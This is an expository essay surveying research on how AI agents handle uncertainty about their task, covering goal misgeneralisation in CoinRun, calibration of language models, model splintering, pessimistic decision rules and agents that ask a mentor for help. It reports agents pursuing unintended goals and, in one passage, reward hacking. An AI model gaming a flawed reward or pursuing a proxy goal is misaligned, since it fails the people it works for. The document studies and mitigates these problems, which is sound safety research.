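An ensemble takes less computation. A developer trains several models for the same job, with different random starting points or different samples of the data, and measures how widely their predictions vary. If the models have learned the same thing from the data but extrapolate differently, their predictions will be similar for inputs like those in the data and will vary more for other inputs.

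Suppose model i's prediction is the true value plus b + eᵢ, where b is an error that all the models share and eᵢ is model i's own error. The spread of the predictions depends only on the eᵢ, because b shifts every prediction equally. Five models might value the shortcut at 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 when its true value is −20. Their standard deviation is about 0.6, so a robot that used it to measure uncertainty would be very confident. Adding more models wouldn't help if they were all trained on the same data and extrapolated in the same way.

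Other methods measure how unusual the situation is, without using the predictions. Support vector data description (SVDD), for example, fits the tightest boundary around the training examples and scores a new situation by its distance from the centre. But a distance is only useful if it reflects the differences that matter for the task. New wallpaper changes far more pixels in a robot's view of a kitchen than a small vase does, but only the vase should affect how the robot makes coffee.

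Plaut gives the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm and the other 3.1 mm, which look almost identical and usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good measure of distance would have to treat the two spots as far apart. Plaut considers it an open question whether standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs amount to computing such distances.

### The coin that moved

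One test of these measures uses CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player jumps over walls and gaps, avoids enemies and tries to collect a coin. During training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, and in Plaut's account the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went on to the right-hand wall, still avoiding the enemies skilfully.

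Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one in training but no longer does. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a game in which the agent is meant to collect a coin, and points out that the training levels don't determine whether the reward is for getting the coin or for reaching the end of the level. The agent will therefore fail unless its learning algorithm happens to favour the coin. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this situation goal-environment ambiguity.

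Trinh and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let an agent ask a mentor for help, which consistently improved its performance. But with methods that used its internal state to decide when to ask, the agent asked only after it had made a mistake. Further investigation suggested that this internal state did not represent at all the coin the agent was meant to reach.

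In a 2026 follow-up by Czempin and colleagues, which Plaut summarises, the mentor played the rest of the level once the agent asked. The researchers compared each method's average score at different rates of asking. Their baseline handed randomly chosen levels to the mentor at the start.

| Method | When the agent asks | Better than the random baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Action probability | The probability of its most likely action falls below a threshold | Yes |
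| Random steps | At each step, with a fixed probability | Yes |
| Ensemble | Several models disagree | No |
| SVDD | The screen or the agent's internal state looks unfamiliar | No |

Plaut and his colleagues suspect that the change was too subtle for the ensemble and SVDD. Researchers usually test such detectors on much larger changes than a small yellow object in a new place. The coin's absence from the agent's internal state may also have contributed, since a detector can't find a change in something the network has discarded. But that can't be the whole explanation, because SVDD also failed when it worked directly from the screen.

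The length of the levels helps explain why random asking succeeds. If the agent asks with a probability of 1% at each step, it has a 33% chance of having asked by step 40 and a 95% chance by step 300. An agent that happens to run into the coin finishes quickly and probably never asks, while one that misses it reaches the wall with plenty of time left, and the mentor eventually takes over. Action probability may work for a similar reason, since the agent never had to choose a move at the far wall without a coin during training.

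Both methods benefit because reaching the wall does no harm. If reaching the wrong goal broke a vase, a robot that asked after working unsuccessfully for a while would usually ask too late. Plaut suggests a version of CoinRun in which reaching the wrong goal kills the agent. Plaut describes every method's success as moderate at best, even in the existing version.

*YRC-Bench* (2025) supports part of this result. In its tests of when agents should hand control to an expert, asking at random often matched or beat more complex strategies. Policies that learned when to ask from the raw observations did better than those that used only the agent's internal representations. The experts were simulated, so the tests don't show how a person would cope with random interruptions.

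More varied training can remove the problem in this game. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of each level learned to find them anywhere in new levels. But the researchers already knew to vary the coin's position. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines more generally whether an agent's training history can predict what it will pursue in unfamiliar settings. It covers more than 100 training procedures, each tested in over 250 new environments.

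### Calibration and ranking in language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. When it answers a multiple-choice question with a letter, the probability of that letter could serve as a measure of its confidence.

Confidence is calibrated if answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and likewise for every other level. But a predictor can ignore its evidence completely and still be calibrated, as *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) points out. A model that is right 60% of the time could report 60% confidence in every answer, which wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

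Confidence can also be useful without being calibrated. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) imagine a model whose confidence is 0.9 whenever it is right and 0.8 whenever it is wrong. These numbers are misleading as probabilities, but they separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. The usual measure of this ability is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is perfect separation.

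Their study, which eventually covered 15 models and five sets of questions, found that models trained for chat were mostly overconfident. In the 2024 version, which covered 14 models, more accurate models were no better calibrated, but their probabilities better predicted which answers were right. AUROC, which measures this predictive ability, rose from 52% for Falcon 7B, which got 29% of the questions right, to 86% for GPT-4 Turbo, which got 87% right. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.83.

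Models without chat training are much better calibrated. Plaut concludes that chat training distorts the information about uncertainty without erasing it. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found something similar in the confidence that models state in words. The models' internal activity contained a well-calibrated estimate of their accuracy, but their stated confidence was almost unrelated to it. Adjusting the output to match the internal estimate made the stated confidence considerably more accurate.

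An agent can use its confidence to decide whether to answer a question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and declining to answer earns nothing. A calibrated model should answer when its confidence exceeds c/(1 + c), which is two-thirds if c is 2. If a model's confidence is not calibrated but tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, someone has to find the right threshold by experiment. Plaut and colleagues did this with just 20 labelled questions and substantially improved the models' scores. But a threshold chosen on one set of questions may be wrong for unfamiliar ones, where the agent most needs it.

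Newer models still vary widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 leading models to state their confidence on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Two scored better than the human tester, while several scored worse than a calibrated baseline that guessed at random. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped, but the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

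A high probability is also less reassuring when a system has searched for the most probable answer. *When are likely answers right?* found that such searches often produced answers that were more probable but less often correct. This resembles the optimiser's curse, since the search favours answers whose probability is overestimated.

These tests mostly use questions with a definite answer. A model can misunderstand a request and still be rightly certain of its answer to the question it thinks the user asked. The CoinRun agent could likewise be sure that it should press "right" because it had never considered that the coin might be the goal.

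### Confidence part-way through a task

An agent working on a long task would ideally notice trouble before doing anything irreversible. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, asked five language models to report their confidence at every step of difficult research tasks. The average AUROC was 85% at the last step, but no more than 60% halfway through the task and below 70% nine-tenths of the way through. Combining several measures of uncertainty didn't improve the early predictions.

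The agents often changed direction, which helps explain the result. On one set of web-browsing tasks, 87% of runs contained at least one detectable change of approach, and the average was 8.5. In one example, an agent was looking for a headmaster who later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% as it tried different searches, then rose to 95% after it found him. The early figures described searches that it later abandoned. Li and colleagues recommend using the final confidence to decide whether to start again, which worked better in their experiments than intervening midway. Waiting until the end suits research, where a failed attempt wastes little but time, but it would not help a robot that had already thrown something away.

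*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that most of the OpenAI models it tested became slightly better at predicting whether they would succeed as they worked through coding tasks, while the Claude models became worse at it and increasingly overconfident.

Training can improve these predictions. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small language model at each step with 1 − (c − Y)², where c is its stated confidence and Y is 1 if the whole attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. The average reward is highest when the stated confidence matches the true chance of success. If that chance is 70%, reporting 70% gives an average reward of 0.79, while reporting 100% gives 0.70.

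The table shows the AUROC on recorded attempts in two text-based games, ALFWorld and TextWorld, and in WebShop, a simulated online shop. It also shows how well the step number and the length of the model's output predicted success without any stated confidence.

| | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence before training | 52% | 58% | 46% |
| Confidence after training | 68% | 72% | 85% |
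| Step number and output length only | 79% | 86% | 80% |
| Trained confidence, adjusted for both | 63% | 68% | 81% |

Training clearly helped, but in both games the trained confidence predicted success less well than step number and output length did. Long attempts are more likely to be failing ones, which is also why random asking worked in CoinRun. The adjusted figures suggest that the model had learned more than this link between length and failure. An agent that Hathidara trained while it played ALFWorld learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to tell a successful attempt from a failing one at the same task. That may partly explain why Li and colleagues found so little signal midway, since an agent can judge early that a task is hard without yet being able to tell which search will work.

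This method relies on the success label. In CoinRun's training levels, an agent that ran to the wall would nearly always succeed, so it would learn to report high confidence. It would probably still report high confidence after the coin moved, because nothing in its training would have linked the coin's position to failure.

### When the features of a concept come apart

Stuart Armstrong gives a more general account of what happened to the CoinRun agent. Armstrong argues that most concepts are labels for features that usually occur together. Happiness, for example, goes with smiling, saying that one is happy and certain chemicals in the brain. Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for cases where such features stop occurring together in a new setting and the label no longer clearly applies.

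Suppose an AI system earns a reward whenever somebody clicks a button to say they were happy with a conversation. In its training data, people who click the button also smile. The system could be learning to produce clicks, smiles or some mixture, and the difference doesn't matter in practice while the two go together. Then it meets people who smile but leave without clicking, and bored people who click at random. The reward has now splintered too, because reward functions that fit the training data equally well recommend different behaviour. The system's own actions can also cause this, for instance if it finds a way to get clicks from people who aren't happy. Armstrong thinks such cases may call for extra caution.

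Armstrong proposes a way to detect the problem. The agent lists reward functions that fit its labelled data and gives each one a weight f(r), which is larger if r fits well and is simple. It then calculates

Σ f(r)m(r) − m(Σ f(r)r)

where m(r) is the most it could expect to score if it planned for r. The first term is what the agent could achieve if it could plan separately for each candidate, and the second is what it can achieve with a single plan for all of them. If the weights add up to one, the difference is the value of learning the right reward function before acting, which was 2.6 for the shortcut.

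Unlike ensemble spread and distance, this measure ignores disagreements that wouldn't affect what the agent should do. But the agent still has to think of the right candidates. If its internal state leaves out the coin, "collect the coin" won't be on its list, and the formula will give a falsely reassuring zero.

Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, argues that AI systems can't be aligned unless they can extend human values correctly to new situations. Armstrong divides this ability into recognising that a situation is new in a way that affects values, working out which concepts apply, and extending the values with less and less human help. Armstrong thinks current systems often fail to recognise such situations. Language models discuss concepts well once somebody has chosen the right ones, but they accept misleading descriptions too readily.

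Armstrong gave Claude Fable 5 a puzzle based on the story of Diogenes, who mocked Plato's definition of man as a featherless biped by producing a plucked chicken. The puzzle described a small, pale and rather stupid creature without saying what it was. The model recognised the story but argued that the creature was human, and never suggested that it might be a chicken. Armstrong concedes that the wording was misleading. A single trick question is also weak evidence, and many people would probably have made the same mistake.

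*CoinRun* (2023), however, describes an agent that kept learning in levels where the coin had moved and went for the coin, even though it received no information about rewards there. The algorithm was an attempt at what Armstrong calls concept extrapolation, so the result supports his hope that designers can build the missing ability. Unlabelled levels can show that the coin and the wall are separate but not which one people want, so the preference for the coin must have come from the algorithm's design or from luck.

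A better challenge to Armstrong's claim comes from an experiment by Bonagiri and colleagues (2025), which Plaut also summarises. The researchers told 12 language models to quit simulated tasks if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information about what to do. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average safety score rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The models could evidently recognise many risky situations when told to look for them. However, the experiment did not compare this instruction with a general one to be careful, so the option to quit may not have caused the improvement. The tasks also tested whether models could spot risk, which is easier than noticing that a familiar concept no longer fits.

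## Planning for the bad possibilities

An agent can measure its uncertainty accurately and still ignore it, as the robot does when it takes the shortcut because its average is higher. A designer can replace the average with a decision rule that gives bad possibilities more weight than their probabilities warrant. The agent may then act cautiously even if it can't ask anyone and will never learn more about its task.

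### Four rules at the shortcut

Four rules of this kind are common:

- **Worst case:** judge each action by its lowest value under any candidate reward function, and pick the action whose lowest value is highest.
- **Mean minus k standard deviations:** subtract k times an action's standard deviation from its mean.
- **Conditional value at risk (CVaR):** judge each action by its average over the worst share α of the possibilities, for example the worst 20%.
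- **Minimax regret:** an action's regret under a candidate is how far it falls short of the best action for that candidate. Pick the action whose greatest regret is smallest.

The table applies them to the known route, the shortcut and the option of sending the owner a photograph first. Sending the photograph has a penalty of 1, so that option is worth 9 if the ground doesn't matter and 5 if it does.

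| Rule | Known route | Shortcut | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 6 | 7 | 8.6 |
| Worst case | 6 | −20 | 5 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 6 | −2 | 7.4 |
| CVaR over the worst 20% | 6 | −5 | 7 |
| Greatest regret (lower is better) | 4 | 26 | 1 |

Under all four cautious rules, the robot prefers the known route to the shortcut, and it needs very little pessimism to do so. The shortcut's standard deviation is 9, so any k above 1/9 is enough. If α is at least 0.1, the shortcut's CVaR is

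[0.1 × (−20) + (α − 0.1) × 10] / α = 10 − 3/α

which is below 6 whenever α is below 0.75.

A robot that plans for the worst case doesn't send the photograph either. If it did, it might incur the penalty and still have to take the known route, which would leave it with 5. Neth's warning that pessimism can discourage an agent from asking applies here, although the robot does ask under the other three rules.

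The rules give different answers when the danger is unlikely. Suppose the chance that the ground matters is one in a thousand, so the shortcut is worth 9.97 on average. A robot using the worst-case or minimax-regret rule would still take the known route, because neither rule uses probabilities. Under the other two rules, it would refuse the shortcut only if k were above about 4.2 or α were below 0.0075.

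Subtracting standard deviations also penalises outcomes that are better than expected. Suppose another route is worth 7 with probability 0.9 and 107 with probability 0.1. It beats the known route in both cases, but its standard deviation is 30, so a robot with k = 1 values it at −13 and refuses it. A robot using CVaR or the worst case would accept it.

Minimax regret can make a robot bolder, because missing something good also counts as regret. If the shortcut might be worth 100 instead of 10, staying on the known route risks a regret of 94, while taking the shortcut risks 26. Even an option that the robot would never take can change its choice. Suppose the original example had a third route, worth 40 if the ground doesn't matter and −1,000 if it does. The known route's greatest regret would rise to 34 and the shortcut's to 30, so the robot would now take the shortcut.

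### Treating a written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used worst-case planning to protect Alice's robot from the lava she had forgotten. Their method, inverse reward design, first gives the robot a posterior. For each candidate reward function w, the robot works out how likely Alice would have been to write the function she did:

P(written function | w) ∝ exp(β × S)

S is the average score, under w, of the behaviour that the written function produces in training. A larger β means a more skilled designer.

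Each candidate is a list of weights, one for each terrain feature. A path's score is the sum of each weight times the amount of that feature along the path. Alice's training ground has no lava, so the lava term in S is zero whatever its weight, and the robot learns nothing about lava from her function.

The exact calculation is impractical because it compares the function Alice wrote with every other function she might have written, and each comparison requires a new plan. In one approximation, the robot works out how it would behave in training under the function she wrote, treats this behaviour as if she had demonstrated it β times, and infers the reward function she intended from these demonstrations.

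The robot then draws a sample of candidates from its posterior and chooses the path that scores best under the worst of them. A larger sample makes the robot more cautious. If candidates that penalise the ground make up 10% of the posterior, a sample of two has a 19% chance of including one, and a sample of 20 has an 88% chance.

The robot can look for the worst candidate over the whole path or separately at each step. Suppose a path crosses two unfamiliar surfaces. One candidate scores them −10 and 1, and another scores them 1 and −10. The path totals −9 under either candidate, but taking the worst score at each step gives −20. The step-by-step method is more pessimistic, and it was much more reliable in the researchers' tests. They suspected this was because, for each dangerous surface, it needs only one candidate in the sample that scores that surface low, whereas the whole-path method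 needs a single candidate that scores all of them low.

The main tests used a gridworld called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and in the test maps 5% of the squares were lava. In the simplest version, the robot could identify each type of terrain, including lava. A robot that took the written function literally drove through the lava, while one using inverse reward design went round it. In another version, the robot had two sensors whose readings had always matched in training, but some new squares registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The literal robot went to these squares, while the cautious one went to a target that registered as one on both sensors.

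In the harder tests, the robot received 50 numbers describing each square, with no label for lava. It still avoided lava well when the designer's reward depended directly on those numbers. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot planning for the worst case would also avoid unexpected benefits, such as a giant pot of gold. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to making better use of the posterior.

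### Choosing a zero point

An agent that maximises the mean doesn't need to know the zero point of each candidate's scores. Adding 100 to every score under one candidate raises every action's mean score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. A worst-case agent's choice can depend on the zero point. The table shows the scores for both routes, measured first from the known route and then from the shortcut.

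| Zero point | Known route | Shortcut | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known route | 0 or 0 | 4 or −26 | Known route |
| Shortcut | −4 or 26 | 0 or 0 | Shortcut |

The difference between the two routes under each candidate is the same in both rows, yet the robot's choice changes. The robot picks whichever option serves as the zero point unless another option beats it under every candidate. The designer's choice of zero point therefore determines what the agent will do when in doubt.

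Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several zero points. If the starting position counts as zero, the robot tends to stay put when it is very unsure. If the average features seen in training count as zero, it tries to behave as it did in training. The training average worked best in their tests, which they thought was because the new maps usually still had a familiar-looking path.

Minimax regret avoids this problem because it compares each action with the best one under each candidate. But it still requires the candidates' scores to be on a common scale. In the original example, multiplying every score in the "ground does not matter" column by ten raises the known route's greatest regret to 40, so the robot chooses the shortcut, whose greatest regret is still 26.

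### Learning which actions are safe

Alice's robot plans as though it knew how skilled its designer was. Mohammedalamen and colleagues wanted an agent to learn caution from ordinary training data. In the digit test described earlier, a single neural network rarely took the sure reward of 0.25 when shown images of clothing. They therefore trained an ensemble of 2,000 networks to predict rewards from the same digits.

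Their planning method, k-of-N, repeatedly draws N networks from the ensemble and improves the policy using the average of the k worst predictions. When k equals N, it optimises the ordinary mean. As N grows, the method approaches CVaR over the worst k/N of the possibilities. At the shortcut, a 1-of-2 robot would draw two candidates and use the worse one. The chance that at least one of them penalises the ground is 19%, so the shortcut is worth 10 − 0.19 × 30 = 4.3, and the robot takes the known route. CVaR over the worst half gives a similar value, 4.

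The networks had no information about which action was safe. But the eleventh action always earned 0.25 in training, which pushed each network towards predicting 0.25 for it whatever the picture. According to the 2021 version of the paper, this is why the networks give similar predictions for this action even on pictures unlike any in training, while their predictions for the other ten differ. A pessimistic policy therefore favours the eleventh action.

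The most cautious policy, 1-of-20, took the sure reward for 89% of clothing pictures and 68% of letters. The letters it treated as digits mostly looked like digits, such as "o" and "s". On real digits, it took the sure reward less than 2% of the time, so its caution had little effect on familiar tasks.

Those figures come from planning for one picture at a time. When the researchers optimised a single policy for the whole collection, 1-of-20 took the sure reward for only 29% of clothing pictures, and no policy took it for more than 6% of letters. This resembles the difference between step-by-step and whole-path planning in Lavaland. A network that predicts a poor result for one boot may predict a good one for the next, so the worst network for the whole collection predicts better results overall than the worst networks chosen separately for each picture.

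Other tests had no action that was always safe. In one, naming digit *a* correctly earned *a* + 1 points and naming it incorrectly lost (*a* + 2)/9, so larger digits brought bigger gains and losses. The pessimistic policies chose smaller digits when they saw clothing. In another test, a signal showed whether help was available. The pessimistic policies asked for help much more often than the others when it was available, and never when it wasn't.

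The agent also needed enough training to learn what was safe. With only 1% of the digits and some noise in the rewards, the pessimistic policies were no more cautious than the others, because the networks hadn't learned that the eleventh action was reliable. With 10% of the digits, pessimism had a stronger effect than with all of them.

The last test was a small driving game. In training, obstacles appeared only beside the road, and hitting one carried a penalty. When obstacles later appeared on the road, the ordinary policies almost always drove at full speed. The pessimistic policies drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, because some networks applied the roadside penalty to obstacles on the road too. This benefit depended on the training data containing a similar danger. The method also had to evaluate every policy exactly, which is feasible only in small worlds.

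Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, applied the method to a plant-watering robot that receives rewards in only half of a garden. The other half contains unfamiliar plants. An ordinary robot watered one kind of unfamiliar plant about four times per run, more often than it watered known plants in the half with rewards, possibly because the plant's code was the exact opposite of that of a cactus, which the robot was penalized for watering. Pessimistic robots watered it about a fifth as often and still watered the known plants. But the ordinary robot had hardly watered the other unfamiliar plants, so the result depends mostly on one kind of plant. Nobody had specified whether that plant needed water, so the pessimistic robots may have underwatered it.

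### The price of pessimism

Bajgar and colleagues show how pessimism can change a plan. Their agent knew the reward for every square of a small gridworld except one. It could cut through the unknown square to reach its goal sooner or go round it, and the one demonstration it had seen was consistent with either choice. The agent's mean estimate was 8.0 for cutting through and 5.2 for going round. When it instead maximised the mean minus two standard deviations, the score for cutting through fell to 2.7, so the agent went round. If the deduction is proportional to the number of standard deviations subtracted, any number above about 1.1 would have been enough to change the route.

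They also used 100 random gridworlds to compare policies that maximised the mean with policies that maximised CVaR over the worst 10%. They calculated the posterior with both a slow sampling method and their own faster approximation. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and the best policy under the true reward scores 100, although averages over the candidate reward functions can exceed 100.

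| Posterior | Policy maximises | Average return | Average over the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sampling | Mean | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| Slow sampling | CVaR | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| Fast approximation | Mean | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| Fast approximation | CVaR | 89.6 | 49.7 |

Caution lowered the average return by 16% with the fast approximation and by 4% with slow sampling. In both cases, the improvement in the worst 10% of outcomes was smaller than its standard error. The fast approximation was probably less accurate about extreme possibilities than about the average, so the agent gave up return to avoid the wrong dangers.

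The best policy under the true reward did not avoid squares whose rewards were very uncertain, so it averaged −4.1 over the worst 10% of the posterior. A pessimistic agent would therefore have rejected the policy its designer wanted.

An agent loses less by being cautious if it applies caution selectively. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) studied safety critics, networks that predict how much harm an action will lead to. The uncertainty here is about harm rather than the task, but designers face a similar trade-off. The paper's critic was pessimistic mainly where its predictions were uncertain and the predicted harm was high. The table shows average results for a simulated car that had to press buttons and avoid hazards.

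| Method | Reward | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| No safety critic | 7.51 | 10.30 |
| Standard safety critic | 2.48 | 4.04 |
| Pessimistic everywhere | 6.45 | 6.49 |
| Pessimistic where uncertain and risky | 7.69 | 6.32 |

Selective pessimism reduced harm by 39% with no loss of reward. The standard critic reduced harm by 61% but lost two-thirds of the reward, although its results varied widely. Which is better depends on how bad the harm is. In a running task, however, selective pessimism lowered the average reward from 5.71 to 3.76 while nearly eliminating harm.

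### Caution that shrinks as the agent learns

An agent with a fixed level of pessimism keeps refusing good options long after it has learned enough to accept them. In *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, Ganguly and Křetínský (2026) propose a framework called RATTL, in which an agent becomes less cautious as it learns. The framework deals with uncertainty about the environment, but the same idea can apply to uncertainty about the task.

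A RATTL agent assigns probabilities to several possible environments and averages them to forecast what each action will lead to. It then plans for the worst forecast within a certain distance of that average. The distance is βH, where H is the entropy of its beliefs and β is a setting for caution. If there are only two outcomes, separated by a distance D, and the bad one has probability q, the agent plans as though that probability were

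q + βH/D

Ganguly and Křetínský prove that this is the same as using CVaR with α = q/(q + βH/D). As uncertainty grows, α therefore gets smaller and the agent acts more cautiously.

Suppose the robot at the shortcut applied this rule to its task uncertainty, with β and D both equal to 1. Its entropy is 0.325 in natural units, so it would treat the 10% chance that the ground matters as 42.5%, and the shortcut would be worth −2.75. As the robot gathered evidence that the ground didn't matter, both the probability and the safety margin would shrink, and it would cross once the probability fell below about 2.3%. A robot that maximised expected reward would cross below about 13%.

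In the paper's example, however, the margin makes no difference to what the agent does. Crawling across a bridge is worth 80. Sprinting is worth 99 in benign conditions and −1,001 otherwise. The agent crawls until it is 98.3% confident that conditions are benign, but an agent that only maximised expected reward would switch to sprinting at the same point. RATTL allows for the possibility that crawling also fails, so it deducts the same amount from both actions, and the agent's caution comes entirely from the large loss if sprinting fails.

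Ganguly and Křetínský prove that the agent's caution disappears as it identifies its environment, provided it keeps seeing evidence that distinguishes the possibilities. They report no experiments with learning agents. The framework assumes the true environment is among the possibilities. An agent that becomes confident in a wrong answer loses its caution just as quickly, much as a fully updated agent stops deferring.

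### Removing the ambiguity during training

Designers can try to make an ambiguous task less ambiguous before the agent starts work, instead of making the agent cautious about it. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, do this with a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so the mouse could learn to go to the corner instead of finding the cheese.

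Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of the training mazes, and scores range from 0 to 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so imperfect training may never correct this habit. Minimax-regret training adds an adversary that chooses the mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps choosing mazes with the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to look for it.

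Here, regret is measured across mazes under one known reward function, not across candidate reward functions as in the shortcut example. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training brings the mouse's greatest regret to within ε of the lowest possible, the mouse will score within ε of the best possible on any mixture of mazes, even one made up almost entirely of mazes that were rare in training.

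In the experiments, standard training needed the cheese to be elsewhere in about 10% of the mazes, while all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. The strongest combination worked in all three of the paper's environments even when only 0.001% of the training levels separated the intended goal from the wrong one. But it calculated the best possible score by solving each maze exactly, which is usually impossible in practice. Estimating that score from the mouse's past results was less reliable. In an environment with keys and chests, one method that used such estimates did worse than standard training, because the mouse had rarely scored highly in the levels that mattered most.

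The method requires people to find or create levels where the two goals lead to different behavior, and to reward the agent reliably in those levels. When they can do both, training is better than caution, because the agent learns what they want and doesn't need to avoid everything unfamiliar.

### Is pessimism rational?

In standard decision theory, a utility function already reflects how strongly a person feels about each outcome, including any dislike of risk. If the scores at the shortcut are utilities, the −20 already includes all of the owner's dislike of the tracks, and a robot that subtracts more for risk counts the same harm twice. This argument fits Shah's view that explicit risk aversion should be unnecessary in principle.

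Long-run averages also seem to support it when the risks are independent. Suppose a robot faces 1,000 shortcuts, each with an independent 10% chance of being unwelcome. Taking them all gains 1,000 on average compared with the known routes, with a standard deviation of about 285, so the robot is almost certain to come out ahead. But uncertainty about the task is often shared across decisions. If the same owner either minds all 1,000 shortcuts or none of them, and can't complain until the end, the robot has a 90% chance of gaining 4,000 and a 10% chance of losing 26,000. The average gain is still 1,000, but in a household that minds, there are no gains to offset the losses.

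Economists have also defended pessimism for cases where the probabilities are unclear. In Daniel Ellsberg's well-known example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black can justify both choices. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989) showed that people who satisfy a weakened version of the usual axioms act as though they had a set of probability distributions and judged each action by its lowest expected utility across the set.

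This is milder than assuming the worst outcome. Suppose the robot's evidence is consistent with any probability from 5% to 12% that the ground matters. The shortcut's expected value is then between 6.4 and 8.5, so the robot takes the shortcut. If the range of probabilities extends to 30%, the lowest expected value is 1 and the robot takes the known route.

CVaR is a special case of this approach. Using CVaR over the worst share α is equivalent to planning for the worst distribution that multiplies each original probability by at most 1/α. With α at 20%, the robot allows for a 50% chance that tracks are unwelcome, five times its estimate, which gives the −5 in the first table. The threshold of 0.75 corresponds to a probability of about 13.3%, so the robot should refuse the shortcut if it thinks the true probability could be a third higher than its estimate of 10%.

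Gilboa and Schmeidler's result makes pessimism about unclear probabilities look less arbitrary, but it doesn't show that an agent ought to be pessimistic or how wide a range of probabilities it should consider. Being unsure of a probability isn't enough to justify pessimism either. If the robot thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, the average is still 10% and the shortcut is still worth 7.

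The better justification for caution is that the agent's estimates may be wrong, either because of the optimiser's curse or because the true reward function isn't among its candidates. A safety margin can compensate for errors that the agent doesn't know how to model.

The right size for the margin is harder to determine. The value of k at which the robot turned back was 1/9 at the original shortcut and about 4.2 when the danger was one in a thousand, so no single k produces the same level of caution in every situation. A designer would have to consider the stakes and how often the agent's similar estimates have been wrong.

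The margin also has to grow where the errors are large. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a method that gives less weight to a reward when an ensemble or a group of human raters disagrees about it. The method explicitly assumes that the possible error in the reward rises with disagreement. It is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a flawed reward without achieving what people wanted. Across simulated grid and robot tasks, it reduced such incidents by up to 93.6%.

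That assumption fails when all the models are wrong in the same way. In the earlier example, five models valued the shortcut at between 9 and 11 when its true value was −20. Deducting five standard deviations from their average still leaves about 6.8, so the robot crosses. It also crosses if it plans for the worst of the five, because the lowest value is 9. If none of the models predicts the danger, the robot needs help from someone who knows about it, which is one reason to combine pessimism with a mentor.

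## Guarantees for agents that can call a mentor or fall back

A robot finds two unmarked levers. One leads to a place where it will earn 1 point at every step, the other to a place where it will earn nothing, and it can't leave either place. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The robot can only find out which lever is which by pulling one. Whatever strategy it uses, the lever it is more likely to pull could lead to Hell, in which case it loses at least half of the available reward on average. Planning for the worst case doesn't help, because both levers have the same worst case.

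Theorists measure such losses as regret, which here means the reward a reference policy would have collected over the whole run minus the reward the agent collected. Regret is sublinear if the average loss per step shrinks towards zero as runs get longer. Most methods that guarantee sublinear regret try everything, which only works if the agent can recover from every mistake. Some researchers therefore assume that somebody resets the agent regularly, or that it can always get from any situation to any other. Others, as Plaut and colleagues point out, require only that the agent do as well as possible from wherever it has ended up, so an agent in Hell meets the standard because no agent could do better there.

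If some mistakes are irreparable, the agent needs prior knowledge of what is safe, or somebody to ask.

### The worst of the likeliest models

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) give their agent a mentor and a very broad set of world-models. These models predict rewards as well as observations, so two of them can predict the same observations but different rewards. The agent's uncertainty about its task is therefore part of its uncertainty about which model is right.

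At each step, the agent does the following:

- It updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, then keeps the likeliest world-models, in order, until they cover more than a share β of its belief.
- It finds the plan with the highest expected reward under the worst of those models. That reward is its pessimistic value, Y.
- It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and works out the value X that this mentor would achieve in that world.
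- It lets the mentor act if X exceeds Y by more than a random positive amount Z, or if Y is zero. Otherwise it follows its own plan.

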